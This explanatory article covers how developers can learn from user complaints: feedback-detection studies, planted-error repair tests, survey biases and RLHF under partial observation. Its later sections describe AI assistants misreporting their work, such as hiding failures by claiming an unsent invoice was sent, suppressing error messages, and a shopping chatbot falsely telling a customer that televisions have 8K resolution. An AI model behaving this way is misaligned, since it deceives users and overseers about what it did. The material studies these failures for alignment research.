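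The researchers first labelled every user message after the opening request in 109 conversations, using the feedback categories that Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend published in 2024. Two of them independently labelled about half of the conversations. Their agreement was 0.70 out of a possible 1 on whether a message contained feedback, and 0.60 on which kind it was. In the later parts of long conversations, more than half of the messages contained feedback, partly because the definition was broad. For example, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" counts as feedback because it implies that the first plot was unsatisfactory.

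Software was much worse at finding feedback. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, even with improved instructions and worked examples. Of the messages it flagged, 39% had no feedback. On an easier test with short excerpts, it found 69%.

Liu and colleagues also looked for causes of complaints other than bad answers. Refusals made up under 3% of replies and were no more common before complaints than elsewhere. In LMSYS, though not in WildChat, requests that led to complaints were vaguer and less well written than average. A clarifying question might have helped some of those users more, but few people would identify their own request as the problem.

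The researchers then took 1,000 apparent complaints from each collection and had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers for each, one based on the original request alone and the other also based on the first answer and the complaint. A reward model, a model trained to predict how people would judge an output, then scored both. When the reward model was given only the original request, it scored the answer written with the complaint higher 19% of the time in LMSYS and 9% in WildChat. When it was also given the complaint, the figures rose to 48% and 44%, still slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

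The very low figures are easy to explain. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a judge who sees only the first message has no reason to prefer the vegan version. But this doesn't explain why the complaint still didn't help when the judge could read it. One likely reason is that the researchers used their unreliable detector to find complaints, so many of the messages it picked probably weren't complaints. Users' messages can also be unclear, or ask for changes that make an answer worse. Training other models on the rewritten answers also gave mixed results, with gains on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

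When the judge could see what the user had objected to, GPT-4o-mini's answers usually beat the older models' original ones, whether or not GPT-4o-mini had seen the complaint. A developer with old complaints and a new model may therefore find it easiest to rerun the original requests and see which problems remain.

### Planting errors to test each part of a complaint

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argued in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that complaints are useful and that the usual way of judging answers hides their usefulness. They inserted errors into answers so that they would know for certain what was wrong with each one.

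OpenAI's o3 model first answered 500 difficult questions, mostly about mathematics and programming. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then made four faulty versions of each answer. It reversed a cause and its effect, removed a crucial detail, swapped one name or number for another, or inverted a piece of logic. In one example, removing a detail turned a command that deletes inactive users from a database into one that deletes all users. Human checkers reviewed a sample of these changes and agreed that 92% made the answer wrong.

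The same model wrote three short complaints about each error, in the style of a user typing lazily on a phone. The first gave only the signal that the answer was wrong ("Nope."). The second gave a diagnosis ("Seems like a step is missing."), and the third also gave the remedy ("You forgot to import json."). Two models, the large Gemini 3 Flash and the small Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, then tried to improve the faulty answers with or without a complaint. The table gives the percentage of answers in which they repaired the planted error.

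| What the complaint said | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| No complaint | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| An error exists | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Each addition helped both models. The large model got about 70% of the total benefit without the remedy, because it could usually work out the fix once it knew what was wrong. The small model got only about half. So developers lose less by setting aside a user's proposed remedy when the model making the repair is more capable.

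Telling a model only that something is wrong can also mislead it. For errors that reversed cause and effect, this feedback lowered the large model's repair rate from 84.8% to 79.6%. The drop may be chance, since the comparison used only about 100 questions, but a model given so little detail could easily change the wrong part.

The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 complaints from real conversations. When the models were shown the complaint, the share of answers that dealt with it rose from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one.

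### Why a judge may prefer the unrepaired answer

Developers often use one language model to judge which of two answers by another is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare two revisions of each answer, one written with a complaint and one without, but didn't show Gemini the complaint. On the planted errors, Gemini picked the large model's revision written without the complaint 38% of the time and the one written with it 27% of the time, and rated the rest as ties.

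This isn't necessarily a mistake, since both versions had often fixed the error and the one written without the complaint might be better in other ways. Even in the 205 cases where only the version written with the complaint had fixed the error, though, the judge chose that version just 55% of the time. In similar cases from real conversations, it chose the answer that had dealt with the complaint 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

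Yet the judge could recognise the planted errors. At least 96% of the time, it preferred the original answer to a copy that differed only in the error. It had difficulty once a model had rewritten both answers. Models that weren't given a complaint changed tone and formatting more, and the judge seems to have preferred the more polished answers.

Gemini 3 Flash also had trouble recognising some of the same errors as the small model it was judging. When it judged pairs of the small model's answers in which only one had repaired the error, it chose correctly 88% of the time if it could repair the error itself without an explanation of the fix, but 72% of the time if it had needed one. A model is therefore least reliable as a judge of the errors for which a user's complaint is most valuable.

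This may partly explain Liu and colleagues' disappointing results. However, they used a different kind of judge, which found no advantage even when it could see the complaint.

### What remains uncertain about real remedies

The model that wrote the complaints had just planted the errors itself, so every diagnosis and remedy was correct by construction. The planted errors therefore can't show that users' remedies are right. A real user might say that a program needs a different library when the fault is a misspelt file name. To find out how much harm this does, researchers would have to supply plausible but wrong remedies and count how often models follow them.

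The test on real conversations doesn't settle the question either, because it measured whether the new answer did what the complaint asked. If a user wrongly insists that a battle took place in 1645 and the model changes the date, the repair counts as a success even though the answer is worse. The measurement was also unreliable. Agreement between automatic and human verdicts on whether a repair had worked was 0.81 on the planted errors but 0.24 on real conversations. The large gains on real conversations are encouraging, but their exact size deserves little weight.

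Many real complaints also apply only to the person who made them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to judge whether acting on each complaint would improve the answer for other people with the same question, and only 47.9% met that test. A human who reviewed 165 of these decisions agreed with 86%. The person who wanted vegan pasta had a good reason to complain, but a developer who made every pasta recipe vegan would dissatisfy many other users.

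### Testing a diagnosis and trying a remedy

Suppose a manager uses an AI system to summarise meetings. She complains that the summaries are useless because they are too long, and asks for a limit of five lines.

The developer should accept the manager's complaint as evidence of a problem. Unless there is reason to think she is insincere, the summaries aren't meeting her needs, even if her diagnosis is wrong. If the developer finds that her summaries are shorter than most people's, they should look for another cause rather than close the complaint.

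The developer can then test the diagnosis. If the manager had said that a summary left out the budget decision, the developer could check the transcript. "Too long" is harder to check because it is a claim about what caused her reaction. The developer can show her two summaries, one shorter and one of the original length with the decisions moved to the top, and ask which is more useful. The order should be random, since order alone can sway people, and she shouldn't know which change the developer expects to work. If she consistently prefers the second, her annoyance probably came from being unable to find the decisions, and length only seemed like a plausible explanation.

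The five-line limit is a hypothesis about what will help. The developer can try it on the manager's own account, because it takes little effort and is easy to undo. Before imposing it on everyone, the developer should compare it with other remedies, including some the manager didn't suggest, and check what it removes. A five-line summary might suit the manager but leave out a colleague's task. If a model helps judge the results, it should see the original complaint, or it may choose a summary for its formatting instead of for how well it fixes the problem.

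Some remedies need much less testing. A programmer who says that a line of code needs "less than" instead of "greater than" may well be right about the problem, the cause and the fix, and the developer can check by running the code.

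## Correcting for bias in what people report

A manager who says her meeting summaries are useless may be right about the problem but misstate how bad it is. She might claim she would pay double for a tool that worked, soften her complaint because the developer seems nice, or exaggerate it to get a quicker fix. Survey researchers have studied these distortions for decades, and for some they have measured the size of the error and how much of it a correction removes.

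### Promised money and real money

Economists use the term hypothetical bias for people's tendency to say they would pay more than they really would. They became much more interested in it after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, when lawyers had to work out how much protecting Alaska's wildlife and coast was worth.

To measure the bias, researchers compare what people say they would pay for something with what people spend when the money is real. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) combined 132 such studies. On average, people named almost twice as much as they spent, according to a university press release (Crane, 2018, *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*). *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (Fitzgerald, 2026) cites estimates of average overstatement from 35% to 200%, the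 higher one from a 2001 analysis by List and Gallet. A more recent analysis of 462 observations, *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, again found a factor of two.

Much of this research concerns public goods such as clean water. The bias is smaller for things people buy in shops, averaging 21% across the 77 studies combined in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020). It was larger for expensive products, probably because people don't have to consider whether they can afford something when the question is hypothetical. Marketing textbooks advise against asking people directly what they would pay, and recommend inferring it from their choices among hypothetical products. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that this indirect method overstated real payments by about ten percentage points more than the direct question did.

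Researchers commonly correct for overstatement by warning people that respondents tend to overstate and asking them not to (which economists call cheap talk), asking how certain each person is of her answer, or stressing that honest answers matter. Crane reports that cheap talk removed 41% of the gap between stated and actual payments, certainty questions 99%, and honesty appeals 95%. If people name twice what they would pay, removing 41% of the gap lowers the stated amount by about a fifth. *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2019) similarly found a reduction of about 20% across 67 studies. The 99% deserves more caution, because researchers have to choose a cut-off for certainty, and the right one for one product may be wrong for another.

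The ratio of stated to real values varies too much around its average to correct every stated amount by simply dividing it by two. In one review that Stefani, Scarpa and Lombardi cite, the ratio ranged from 0.75 to 26. If a user says she would pay $20 for a version without advertisements, halving gives $10, but dividing by those two extremes gives about $27 and $0.77.

Developers often care less about how much people value a version than about which of two versions they value more. Fitzgerald shows that the average bias in stated amounts does not determine the bias in this comparison. Suppose people say they would pay $20 for the old version and $24 for the new one. If they would really pay $10 and $14, they have overstated both amounts but the $4 difference is correct. If they would really pay $10 for either, the survey shows an improvement that people don't actually value. When Fitzgerald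 re-analysed three experiments, the bias in the average and the bias in the comparison sometimes had opposite signs.

The most direct check is to offer the improved version at a price and see who buys it. That requires a finished product, which the developer may not want to build before knowing whether anyone would pay for it.

### Insensitivity to numbers

In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked three separate groups of people what they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The first group heard that the measure would save 2,000 birds, the second 20,000 and the third 200,000. Their answers averaged $80, $78 and $88, so the third group offered only 10% more than the first to save a hundred times as many birds.

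The usual explanation is that people picture one oil-soaked bird and report how strongly they feel about it, whatever the number of birds. Defenders of such surveys reply that this one was badly designed. Besides giving the numbers, it described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, and someone who focused on the percentages could reasonably have thought the three cases similar. Other surveys have found that people are willing to pay more for a larger benefit, though often less than in proportion.

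The anger in a complaint is an unreliable measure of the harm, since a user who lost one document may write as angrily as one who lost fifty. Developers can correct for this by asking the user what happened and how bad it was, then counting the cases themselves from the records. This takes work, and some harms, such as a condescending tone, are hard to count.

### Politeness and respectable answers

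People soften criticism when the person they are criticising asks for it, and they seem to do this even with machines. In experiments that Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney published in 1999, people who rated a computer's performance on that same computer gave it better ratings than people who answered on a different computer or on paper. A chatbot that ends a conversation by asking "Was I helpful?" is therefore probably using the method that gets the most flattering answers. A separate form would get franker answers, but fewer people would fill it in.

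People may also complain because they want to look good. The woman with the video feed may say she wants less of it because that is the respectable thing to say. A developer who assumed that people always understate their dissatisfaction out of politeness would then correct her answer in the wrong direction.

For sensitive subjects, researchers sometimes use a list experiment. Suppose a firm wants to know how many employees think the AI assistant their manager bought is useless. It shows 1,000 of them four harmless statements and asks only how many they agree with. Another 1,000 see the same four plus "the new assistant is useless". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% agree with the extra statement, and the firm has learned this without asking anyone to admit it.

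This protection makes the estimate much less precise. If individual counts typically vary by about one statement, the estimate of 30% has a margin of error of roughly nine points either way. Asking all 2,000 people directly would reduce the margin to about two points, but fear may distort their answers. The firm also can't use the list to identify which employees are unhappy, so it can't help them individually.

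### Starting figures and wording

In the experiment with social security numbers, people whose last digits were above the median offered between 57% and 107% more for the same goods than people whose digits were below it. Researchers can create the same problem by mentioning a price. Burone and Leitner (2025) asked three groups yes-or-no questions about paying for better health, starting each group at a different amount, and found that the starting amount had a sizeable effect on the values people gave.

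The wording of a question also affects what people report. In a comparison published in 1941, 54% of Americans said their country should "forbid" public speeches against democracy, but 75% said no when asked whether it should "allow" them. Forbidding and not allowing are the same policy, so the choice of verb apparently shifted the result by 21 percentage points.

A complaint form can avoid suggesting a figure by leaving the answer box empty. "How many hours did you lose to this problem?" is better without "for example, 5" after it. If a form has to suggest a figure, the developer can vary it at random and measure how much the answers change. This requires more respondents, and it shows how much the wording matters but not which wording is right. If the answers change a lot, the most likely explanation is that people had no settled view before they were asked.

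### Exaggerating to get a result

People who know that complaints bring change have a reason to exaggerate their dissatisfaction. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, by Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), gives an example in which three people rate a chatbot's answer from 0 to 10. Two of them give it a 6. The third thinks it deserves a 3, which would make the average 5. If she gives it a 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to what she wanted.

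Using the median, the middle rating, removes this incentive. The median is 6 whether she says 3 or 0, and nobody can move it closer to her own view by giving a false rating. But the median also doesn't reflect how extreme a sincere rating is. If three users rate an answer 8 and two rate it 0 because it gave them dangerous medical advice, the median is 8, the same as if those two had been mildly disappointed and rated it 7. This makes the median a poor way to summarise complaints about rare but serious harm. It also gives no protection against someone with several accounts. If the unhappy rater in the first example opened two more accounts and entered 3 from each, the median would drop from 6 to 3.

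Telling people that their answers will have consequences reduces hypothetical bias by making them take the question more seriously, but it also gives them a reason to exaggerate. Economists' standard solution is a yes-or-no vote on a proposal with a fixed price that everyone would have to pay if it passed. Voters have no way to exaggerate, so they should say yes if they want the improvement at that price and no if they don't. The drawback, as Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025) point out, is that each answer contains very little information. A yes at $10 could mean that the improvement is worth $11 to the voter, or $500.

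People who answer strategically may understate as well as exaggerate. Schmidt and Bijmolt note that customers who suspect a survey will influence prices have a reason to understate what they would pay. So before correcting for this, a developer has to work out how people think their answers will be used.

### Different ways of using a rating scale

Two people can agree completely about an answer and give it different scores. To correct for this, researchers ask both of them to rate the same hypothetical cases. Suppose one person's ratings run from 2 for the worst case to 6 for the best, while the other's run from 1 to 9. If each spreads her ratings evenly, the first person's rating r corresponds to this rating by the second:

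1 + 8 × (r − 2) / 4

The first person's 4 is therefore equivalent to the second's 5, since both are halfway up, and the first person's 5 is equivalent to the second's 7. If the first person's rating of a chatbot falls from 5 to 4 after an update, that is as bad as a fall from 7 to 5 by the second. A developer who compared only the raw changes would think the first person minded half as much.

The correction assumes that both people see the cases alike. If a case describes a chatbot giving the wrong time for a train, a villager with one train a day pictures a ruined day, while a Londoner pictures a five-minute wait. They will rate the case differently even if they use the scale identically, and the correction would then create a difference where there was none.

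Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, tried to reduce this problem by including questions that leave nothing to imagine, such as how dark a grey circle is. They asked 3,358 American online workers 18 questions, some of this kind and some hypothetical, and described each person by two numbers. The shifter is how high the person rates things in general, and the stretcher is how far they spread their ratings out. Both varied widely from person to person. On a scale from 0 to 100, people's general level of rating typically differed from the average by about eight points. Two cases that the average person rated ten points apart could be four points apart for one person and sixteen for another.

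The correction seems to work. People rated their own height on the 0 to 100 scale and also gave it in feet and inches. The correction raised the strength of the relationship between the two from 0.49 to 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. For weight, the strength rose from 0.40 to 0.91.

But the method doesn't work for one person at a time. Suppose the person who uses 2 to 6 carelessly rates the best case 5 instead of 6. The formula would then divide by 3 instead of 4, and turn her 4 into a 6.3 instead of a 5. The same slip would cause a bigger error for someone who uses a narrower part of the scale. Even with 18 questions, Benjamin and colleagues found their estimates for individuals too noisy to use, so they corrected averages and other statistics for whole groups. A developer could use the method to compare ratings in two countries, but shouldn't use it to decide that a particular user's 3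 is really a 5.

The correction hardly changed how life satisfaction varied with age, income and similar characteristics, but it did change some of the results for anxiety. It also has to be repeated, because the way people use rating scales changes over time. When people answered again about seven weeks later, nearly 90% of the variation in how far they spread their ratings had persisted, but only 55% of the variation in how high they rated things.

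Comparing each user's ratings only with her own earlier ones is a less demanding alternative. This removes a constant tendency to rate high or low, but a user who spreads her ratings widely will still seem to care more about every change.

### What people regret sooner and later

What people complain about may depend on when they complain. Gilovich and Medvec (1994), in *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret*, argued that people regret their actions more in the short term and their failures to act more in the long term. They asked 32 people in Ithaca, New York, to think of their most regrettable action and failure to act, both from the past week and from their whole lives, and to say which they regretted more in each period. 53% chose the action for the past week, but only 16% did for their whole lives.

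Gilovich and Medvec suggest several reasons why people come to regret missed chances more than bad actions. People do more to repair a bad action, for example by divorcing someone they shouldn't have married. The harm an action did is limited to what happened, but people can keep imagining more good that might have come from a missed chance. And the fears that stopped someone from acting look less convincing later. Cornell graduates a few years out of college thought an extra course would have taken less time from their sleep and social life than current students thought it would.

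Later studies found the same general pattern, but much weaker. Yeung (2021), in *Revisiting the temporal pattern of regret in action and inaction*, repeated four of the original studies with 988 people. The pattern appeared, with smaller effects, when people predicted the regrets of characters in a story, and people looking back on their lives again regretted inaction more. But the only comparison of people's own regrets from the past week with those from their whole lives failed to replicate.

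*A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets* (Richardson and Gilovich, 2023) then used 2,600 cards filled in by visitors to a Chicago science museum. Among those asked about the last few days, 58% regretted an action more than an inaction, compared with 51% of those asked about their lives. The shift was in the predicted direction, but it was seven points instead of 37. Many of the visitors may have been children, who haven't had long to regret missed opportunities. Even so, in *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets* (Towers, Williams and colleagues, 2016), participants' greatest regrets were on average more than 20 years old, and only 54% were about inaction.

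There is also some doubt about how much the older regrets hurt. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected that long-term regrets about inaction are mostly wistful. *Varieties of regret*, a joint paper by Gilovich, Medvec and Kahneman, settled part of the disagreement. It found that regretted actions mainly provoke "hot" emotions such as anger. Angry people are presumably more likely than wistful ones to write to customer support.

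If complaints follow the same pattern, a developer who collects them straight away will hear too much about what an AI system did and too little about what it failed to do. A user will complain today that an assistant deleted her photographs, but may take years to mind that it never encouraged her to apply for a better job. This is an extrapolation, because the studies asked people about their own decisions, not a machine's. Asking the same users again some months later would test it, but the answers would arrive late, some users would have left, and the rest would be relying on memory. Given the replications, the developer should expect a modest difference, and shouldn't reweight complaints using the Ithaca figures, which come from only 32 people.

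### Deciding what counts as a bias

Either the Cornell graduates or the students may have misjudged the extra course. The students knew how tired they were, but may have been too tired to judge what the course was worth. A researcher can measure the difference between the two groups' answers, but calling one group's answers biased requires a view about whether people judge a course better while studying or after graduating.

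The same is true of the other corrections. Schmidt and Bijmolt treat real payment as the benchmark because it "reflects consumers' actual valuation of a product". But payment also reflects how much money people have. A poor woman who says that clean water is worth $50 a month to her and then pays $10 may have overstated what she would spend without overstating how much she needs the water. Wuyang Hu, an economist who helped find that people name twice what they pay, says he is also sceptical of the "real" payments, because people make them in experiments and sometimes know that someone is watching. Benjamin and colleagues call their corrected ratings "common-scale" and avoid the word "true", because deciding what counts as someone's true well-being would take further philosophical assumptions.

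These are normative assumptions, and some are much safer than others. Few people would defend the effect of the social security numbers, but politeness is much less clearly just an error. Someone who gives a struggling waiter a good rating may intend to be kind to him.

Insincere statements can also be informative. An employee who wants her colleague's job may take great care to deny it, while someone with no interest in the job would have nothing to hide. Armstrong therefore suggests using lies as evidence about values. Developers would train an AI system to recognise when people are lying about facts, then have it examine what they say about their values. This relies on the normative assumption that lies about values look like lies about facts. One reader objected that many people who claim values they don't live by are sincere. A man who thinks of himself as an animal lover and doesn't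 notice that he treats animals badly would show no signs of lying. The method also seems better suited to conversations than to typed complaints, which lack hesitations and facial expressions.

Conitzer and colleagues ask whether the "true" values behind a correction correspond to anything real, and whether correcting for bias might remove valuable information. They also warn that someone could deliberately use such corrections to remove inconvenient feedback. This wouldn't be difficult. Suppose a company replaces its chatbot with a cheaper one and complaints double. An analyst could discount the angriest messages as exaggeration, the earliest as resistance to change and the vaguest as noise. Some research supports each step, and after all three the adjusted figures could show no increase.

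A company can make its corrections harder to misuse by choosing them before it sees the complaints, applying them to praise as well, and publishing the results with and without them. Some distortions, especially politeness, make a product look better than it is, so honest corrections should sometimes make the results worse. If a company's corrections only ever reduce the number of complaints, outsiders have good reason to ask for the original complaints.

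## Weighing reports from people who know different amounts

A sincere, calm person who is free of the usual survey biases can still mislead a developer if she did not see what happened. Correcting her report for politeness or exaggeration won't help, because it already accurately describes what she saw.

### Two assistants and a record of their failures

Suppose a company tests two AI assistants on 100 office tasks each. Assistant A fails on 10, and users can see every failure. Assistant B fails on 20 but hides 15 of them, for example by reporting that it has sent an invoice that is still in the drafts folder. Users complain about every failure they see and about nothing else, so the company receives 10 complaints about A and 5 about B. If it chooses the assistant with fewer complaints, it will choose B, which fails twice as often.

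Now suppose the company gives users a record of what each assistant really did, including the invoices still in drafts. The ranking reverses.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks failed | 10 | 20 |
| Complaints without the record | 10 | 5 |
| Complaints with the record | 10 | 20 |

The record doesn't have to be complete, because B draws more complaints than A once users learn about six of the 15 hidden failures. The company could also check a random 20 of the 95 tasks on which B seems to have succeeded. About 88% of the time, it would find at least two hidden failures, enough to put B's estimated total failures above A's when scaled up to all 95 tasks.

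Making users more suspicious would not have the same effect. A user who assumes that a tenth of apparent successes are failures will credit A with 81 successes and B with 85.5, so B still looks better. To rank them correctly, she has to know that B is the one hiding failures.

The count also gives no extra weight to hidden failures, which are often worse than visible ones because the user doesn't know to redo the task. For example, a user who doesn't know that an invoice wasn't sent won't know to send it.

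### What training on partial observations rewards

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a system on judgements like these. In standard RLHF, people choose between two outputs, and developers fit a reward model to these choices and then train the AI system to score well on it. Lang and colleagues assume that a person sees only some of what happened (partial observation), so different events can look the same to her, whereas earlier analyses assumed that people see everything relevant.

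Write s for everything that happened and O(s) for the part she saw. She fills in the rest with a belief, B(s′ | O(s)), which is the probability she gives to each possible course of events s′. If G(s′) is the true total reward of those events, then ordinary RLHF learns to value s at

V(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

where the sum runs over everything she thinks might have happened. V(s) is how good the events look to her, and training pushes the system to increase it. In the office example, give each success a reward of 1 and each failure 0. A user who takes every apparent success at face value will put A at 90 and B at 95, but the true totals are 90 and 80.

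A person overestimates when V is higher than G and underestimates when it is lower. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two ways for training to go wrong, each by comparison with the behaviour that would really be best:

- In deceptive inflation, the system makes people overestimate it more on average, and it looks better as a result. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive.
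- In overjustification, the system makes people underestimate it less, but the true reward falls.

Overjustification is less obviously a problem, because being well informed sounds good. Lang and colleagues compare it to how a PhD student might use her weekly hour with her adviser. She could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest planning what to do next. If she spends the whole hour proving how hard she worked, the adviser learns more about the past week but has no time to help with the next one.

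Suppose that what a person sees depends only on what happened, without random noise. They prove that if the behaviour that looks best isn't really best, and the behaviour that is really best doesn't look best, then the behaviour that looks best must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

Suspicion alone doesn't solve the problem, as shown by two examples in which an assistant installs software and the user reads a log of what it did. In the first, the assistant can suppress error messages. If the log doesn't mention a package, the user has to guess whether the assistant hid a failed installation or never tried. A user who is too trusting teaches it to hide failures. In the second, a successful installation leaves no message by default, but the assistant can choose to print a long log. It learns to print pages the user doesn't want to read if she is too suspicious of silence.

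### When the true reward is recoverable

Developers could interpret feedback better if they knew what each person saw and what she concluded from it. Even then, her choices would reveal only the average reward she expects given what she sees. Suppose an installation looks equally successful whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, and she thinks the two cases are equally likely. If her feedback implies an average value of 5, she might value both cases at 5, or she might value the installation without suppressed errors at 10 and the other at 0. More feedback based on what she saw would not show which is true.

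Lang and colleagues prove exactly when this problem disappears. Let im Γ be the set of all totals that some reward function could produce, and let ker B be the set of changes to those totals that leave every one of her averages the same. Her feedback determines the true totals, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best, if and only if

ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

Any real change to the rewards must change at least one of her averages. The example with the long log meets this condition, but the one with suppressed errors doesn't.

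Lang and colleagues simulated four versions of the two examples. Ordinary training never found the best behaviour. Training that accounted for the person's beliefs found it in three of the four, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. They also prove that when the condition holds, small mistakes about someone's beliefs cause only small mistakes about her rewards.

In practice, developers would struggle to learn those beliefs. Lang and colleagues admit that real people don't form a belief about every detail of a complex situation or calculate averages over it. Beliefs are also easy to shift. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that changing what people believed an AI agent could do was enough to change their preferences. Someone who wrongly thinks the agent will handle a risky route perfectly may prefer that route.

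Showing people what happened is usually simpler than modelling their ignorance of it. This can take a lot of time, since a full record may run to thousands of lines. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few slow judgements from people who see everything with many quicker ones from people who don't. People could also question the system about what it did, but that only works if its answers are truthful, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

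### Asking again after the consequences

Users eventually discover some hidden failures even without a record. The user who believed her invoice had gone out will learn that it hadn't when the payment doesn't arrive. Developers could therefore wait to ask for her opinion until she knows how things turned out.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a version of this idea with chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot could see the specifications of three products, but the shopper had to ask about them. The researchers trained one chatbot on judgements made at the end of each conversation, and another on judgements made after the judge had also learned how the purchase turned out. They call the second kind hindsight feedback. A larger language model played the shopper, simulated the outcome and gave the judgements.

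During training on immediate judgements, satisfaction rose while the real benefit to shoppers fell below zero. In one conversation, the chatbot told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the products had that resolution, when none did. The version trained with hindsight said that none did.

The simulated outcomes don't have to be perfectly realistic for this to work. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation can produce them without using anything the chatbot told the shopper. The chatbot then can't improve its score by exaggerating, even if the simulation is wrong about televisions.

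They then tried both versions on 200 people recruited online. Each person received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. The benefit score was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

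| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally happy with the two chatbots before they learned the outcome, although one was harming them. Immediate ratings correlated with real benefit for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but there was no detectable correlation for the other. So ratings from similar people were informative only when the chatbot had been truthful, which they couldn't check.

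The experiment made hindsight unusually easy. The researchers told buyers the fact that determined the benefit score, and buyers didn't have to wait months or work out what had caused a bad result. Participants were also shopping to meet a requirement they had been assigned, so their regret was probably milder than that of someone who had bought an expensive television that didn't suit them.

Simulated judges also may not reliably notice what people miss. *RLHS* gave its judge the outcome, but a judge without that information can be as easy to fool as a user. In a test of AI agents described in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a language model acting as judge passed 92.3% of the attempts that the benchmark's own scoring had failed. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a simulated customer who wanted a logo and banner for a YouTube channel.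 The customer gave similar approval to an agent that delivered the image files and to one that delivered only prompts for making them.

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, tried delayed feedback on real conversations. Eight people installed a browser extension that prompted them to rate chatbot conversations on topics such as homework, shopping and travel, and prompted them again when they opened an email that seemed to be on the same topic. Over two weeks, participants rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust in the chatbot's answer changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. One participant had relied on ChatGPT to confidently email colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed.

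This is a useful demonstration but weak evidence that trust generally falls. Of the five qualities the researchers tested, only trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), which could easily be chance with five tests. An email with similar words may also have had nothing to do with the consequences of the advice. Being asked repeatedly may also change people's opinions. One participant said the surveys had made her more aware of how affirming the chatbot was.

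*From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) proposes showing people the simulated consequences of an AI agent's action before they approve it, so that they don't have to discover those consequences through the damage. This could be valuable for actions that are hard to undo, though people would depend on the quality of the simulation.

A person can't see some consequences however long she waits. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a British trial with 2,302 people. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o, 75% said they had followed its advice, but the advice did not improve their well-being. A participant can't easily tell this herself, because she doesn't know how she would have felt without the advice. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) similarly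 reports that chatbots designed to seek a relationship with users improved their mood temporarily, without a long-term benefit to their well-being. A user who says that such a chatbot cheered her up is probably right, but a comparison with other people is better evidence than her own report of whether a month of using it has made her life better.

### What a fully informed person would want

Showing a user the outcome raises the question of how much she must know before her opinion counts as final. One philosophical answer is that she must know everything relevant.

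In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi distinguishes a person's actual preferences, as expressed in choices and words, from his informed preferences, the ones he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. In Harsanyi's example, Ron has pneumonia and wants medicine B, which would do almost nothing for him, but his informed preference is for medicine A, which would work.

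Harsanyi applies the same distinction to satisfaction, and treats dissatisfaction as a low level of it. A person can report how satisfied he is by looking inward, but he can't observe his informed satisfaction, which is how satisfied he would be if he knew the facts and had informed preferences. On this view, a complaint is evidence of what matters, but doesn't measure it directly. B's users are satisfied, but their informed satisfaction would be lower.

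This doesn't allow an expert to replace someone's values with his own. To find out whether quitting is in an addict's true interest, Harsanyi would look to what the addict himself concludes after careful thought. He mentions that Freud refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he preferred to think clearly in torment. A doctor who knew more pharmacology than Freud would still have had no basis for calling this preference mistaken.

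The philosopher Peter Railton changed the question slightly in the 1980s. He asked what a fully informed version of a person would want his actual, less informed self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk because it reminds him of home. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, and milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids. Railton's version avoids the odd result that a lost person shouldn't want a map because he wouldn't need one if he knew everything. His fully informed self would still want him to have one.

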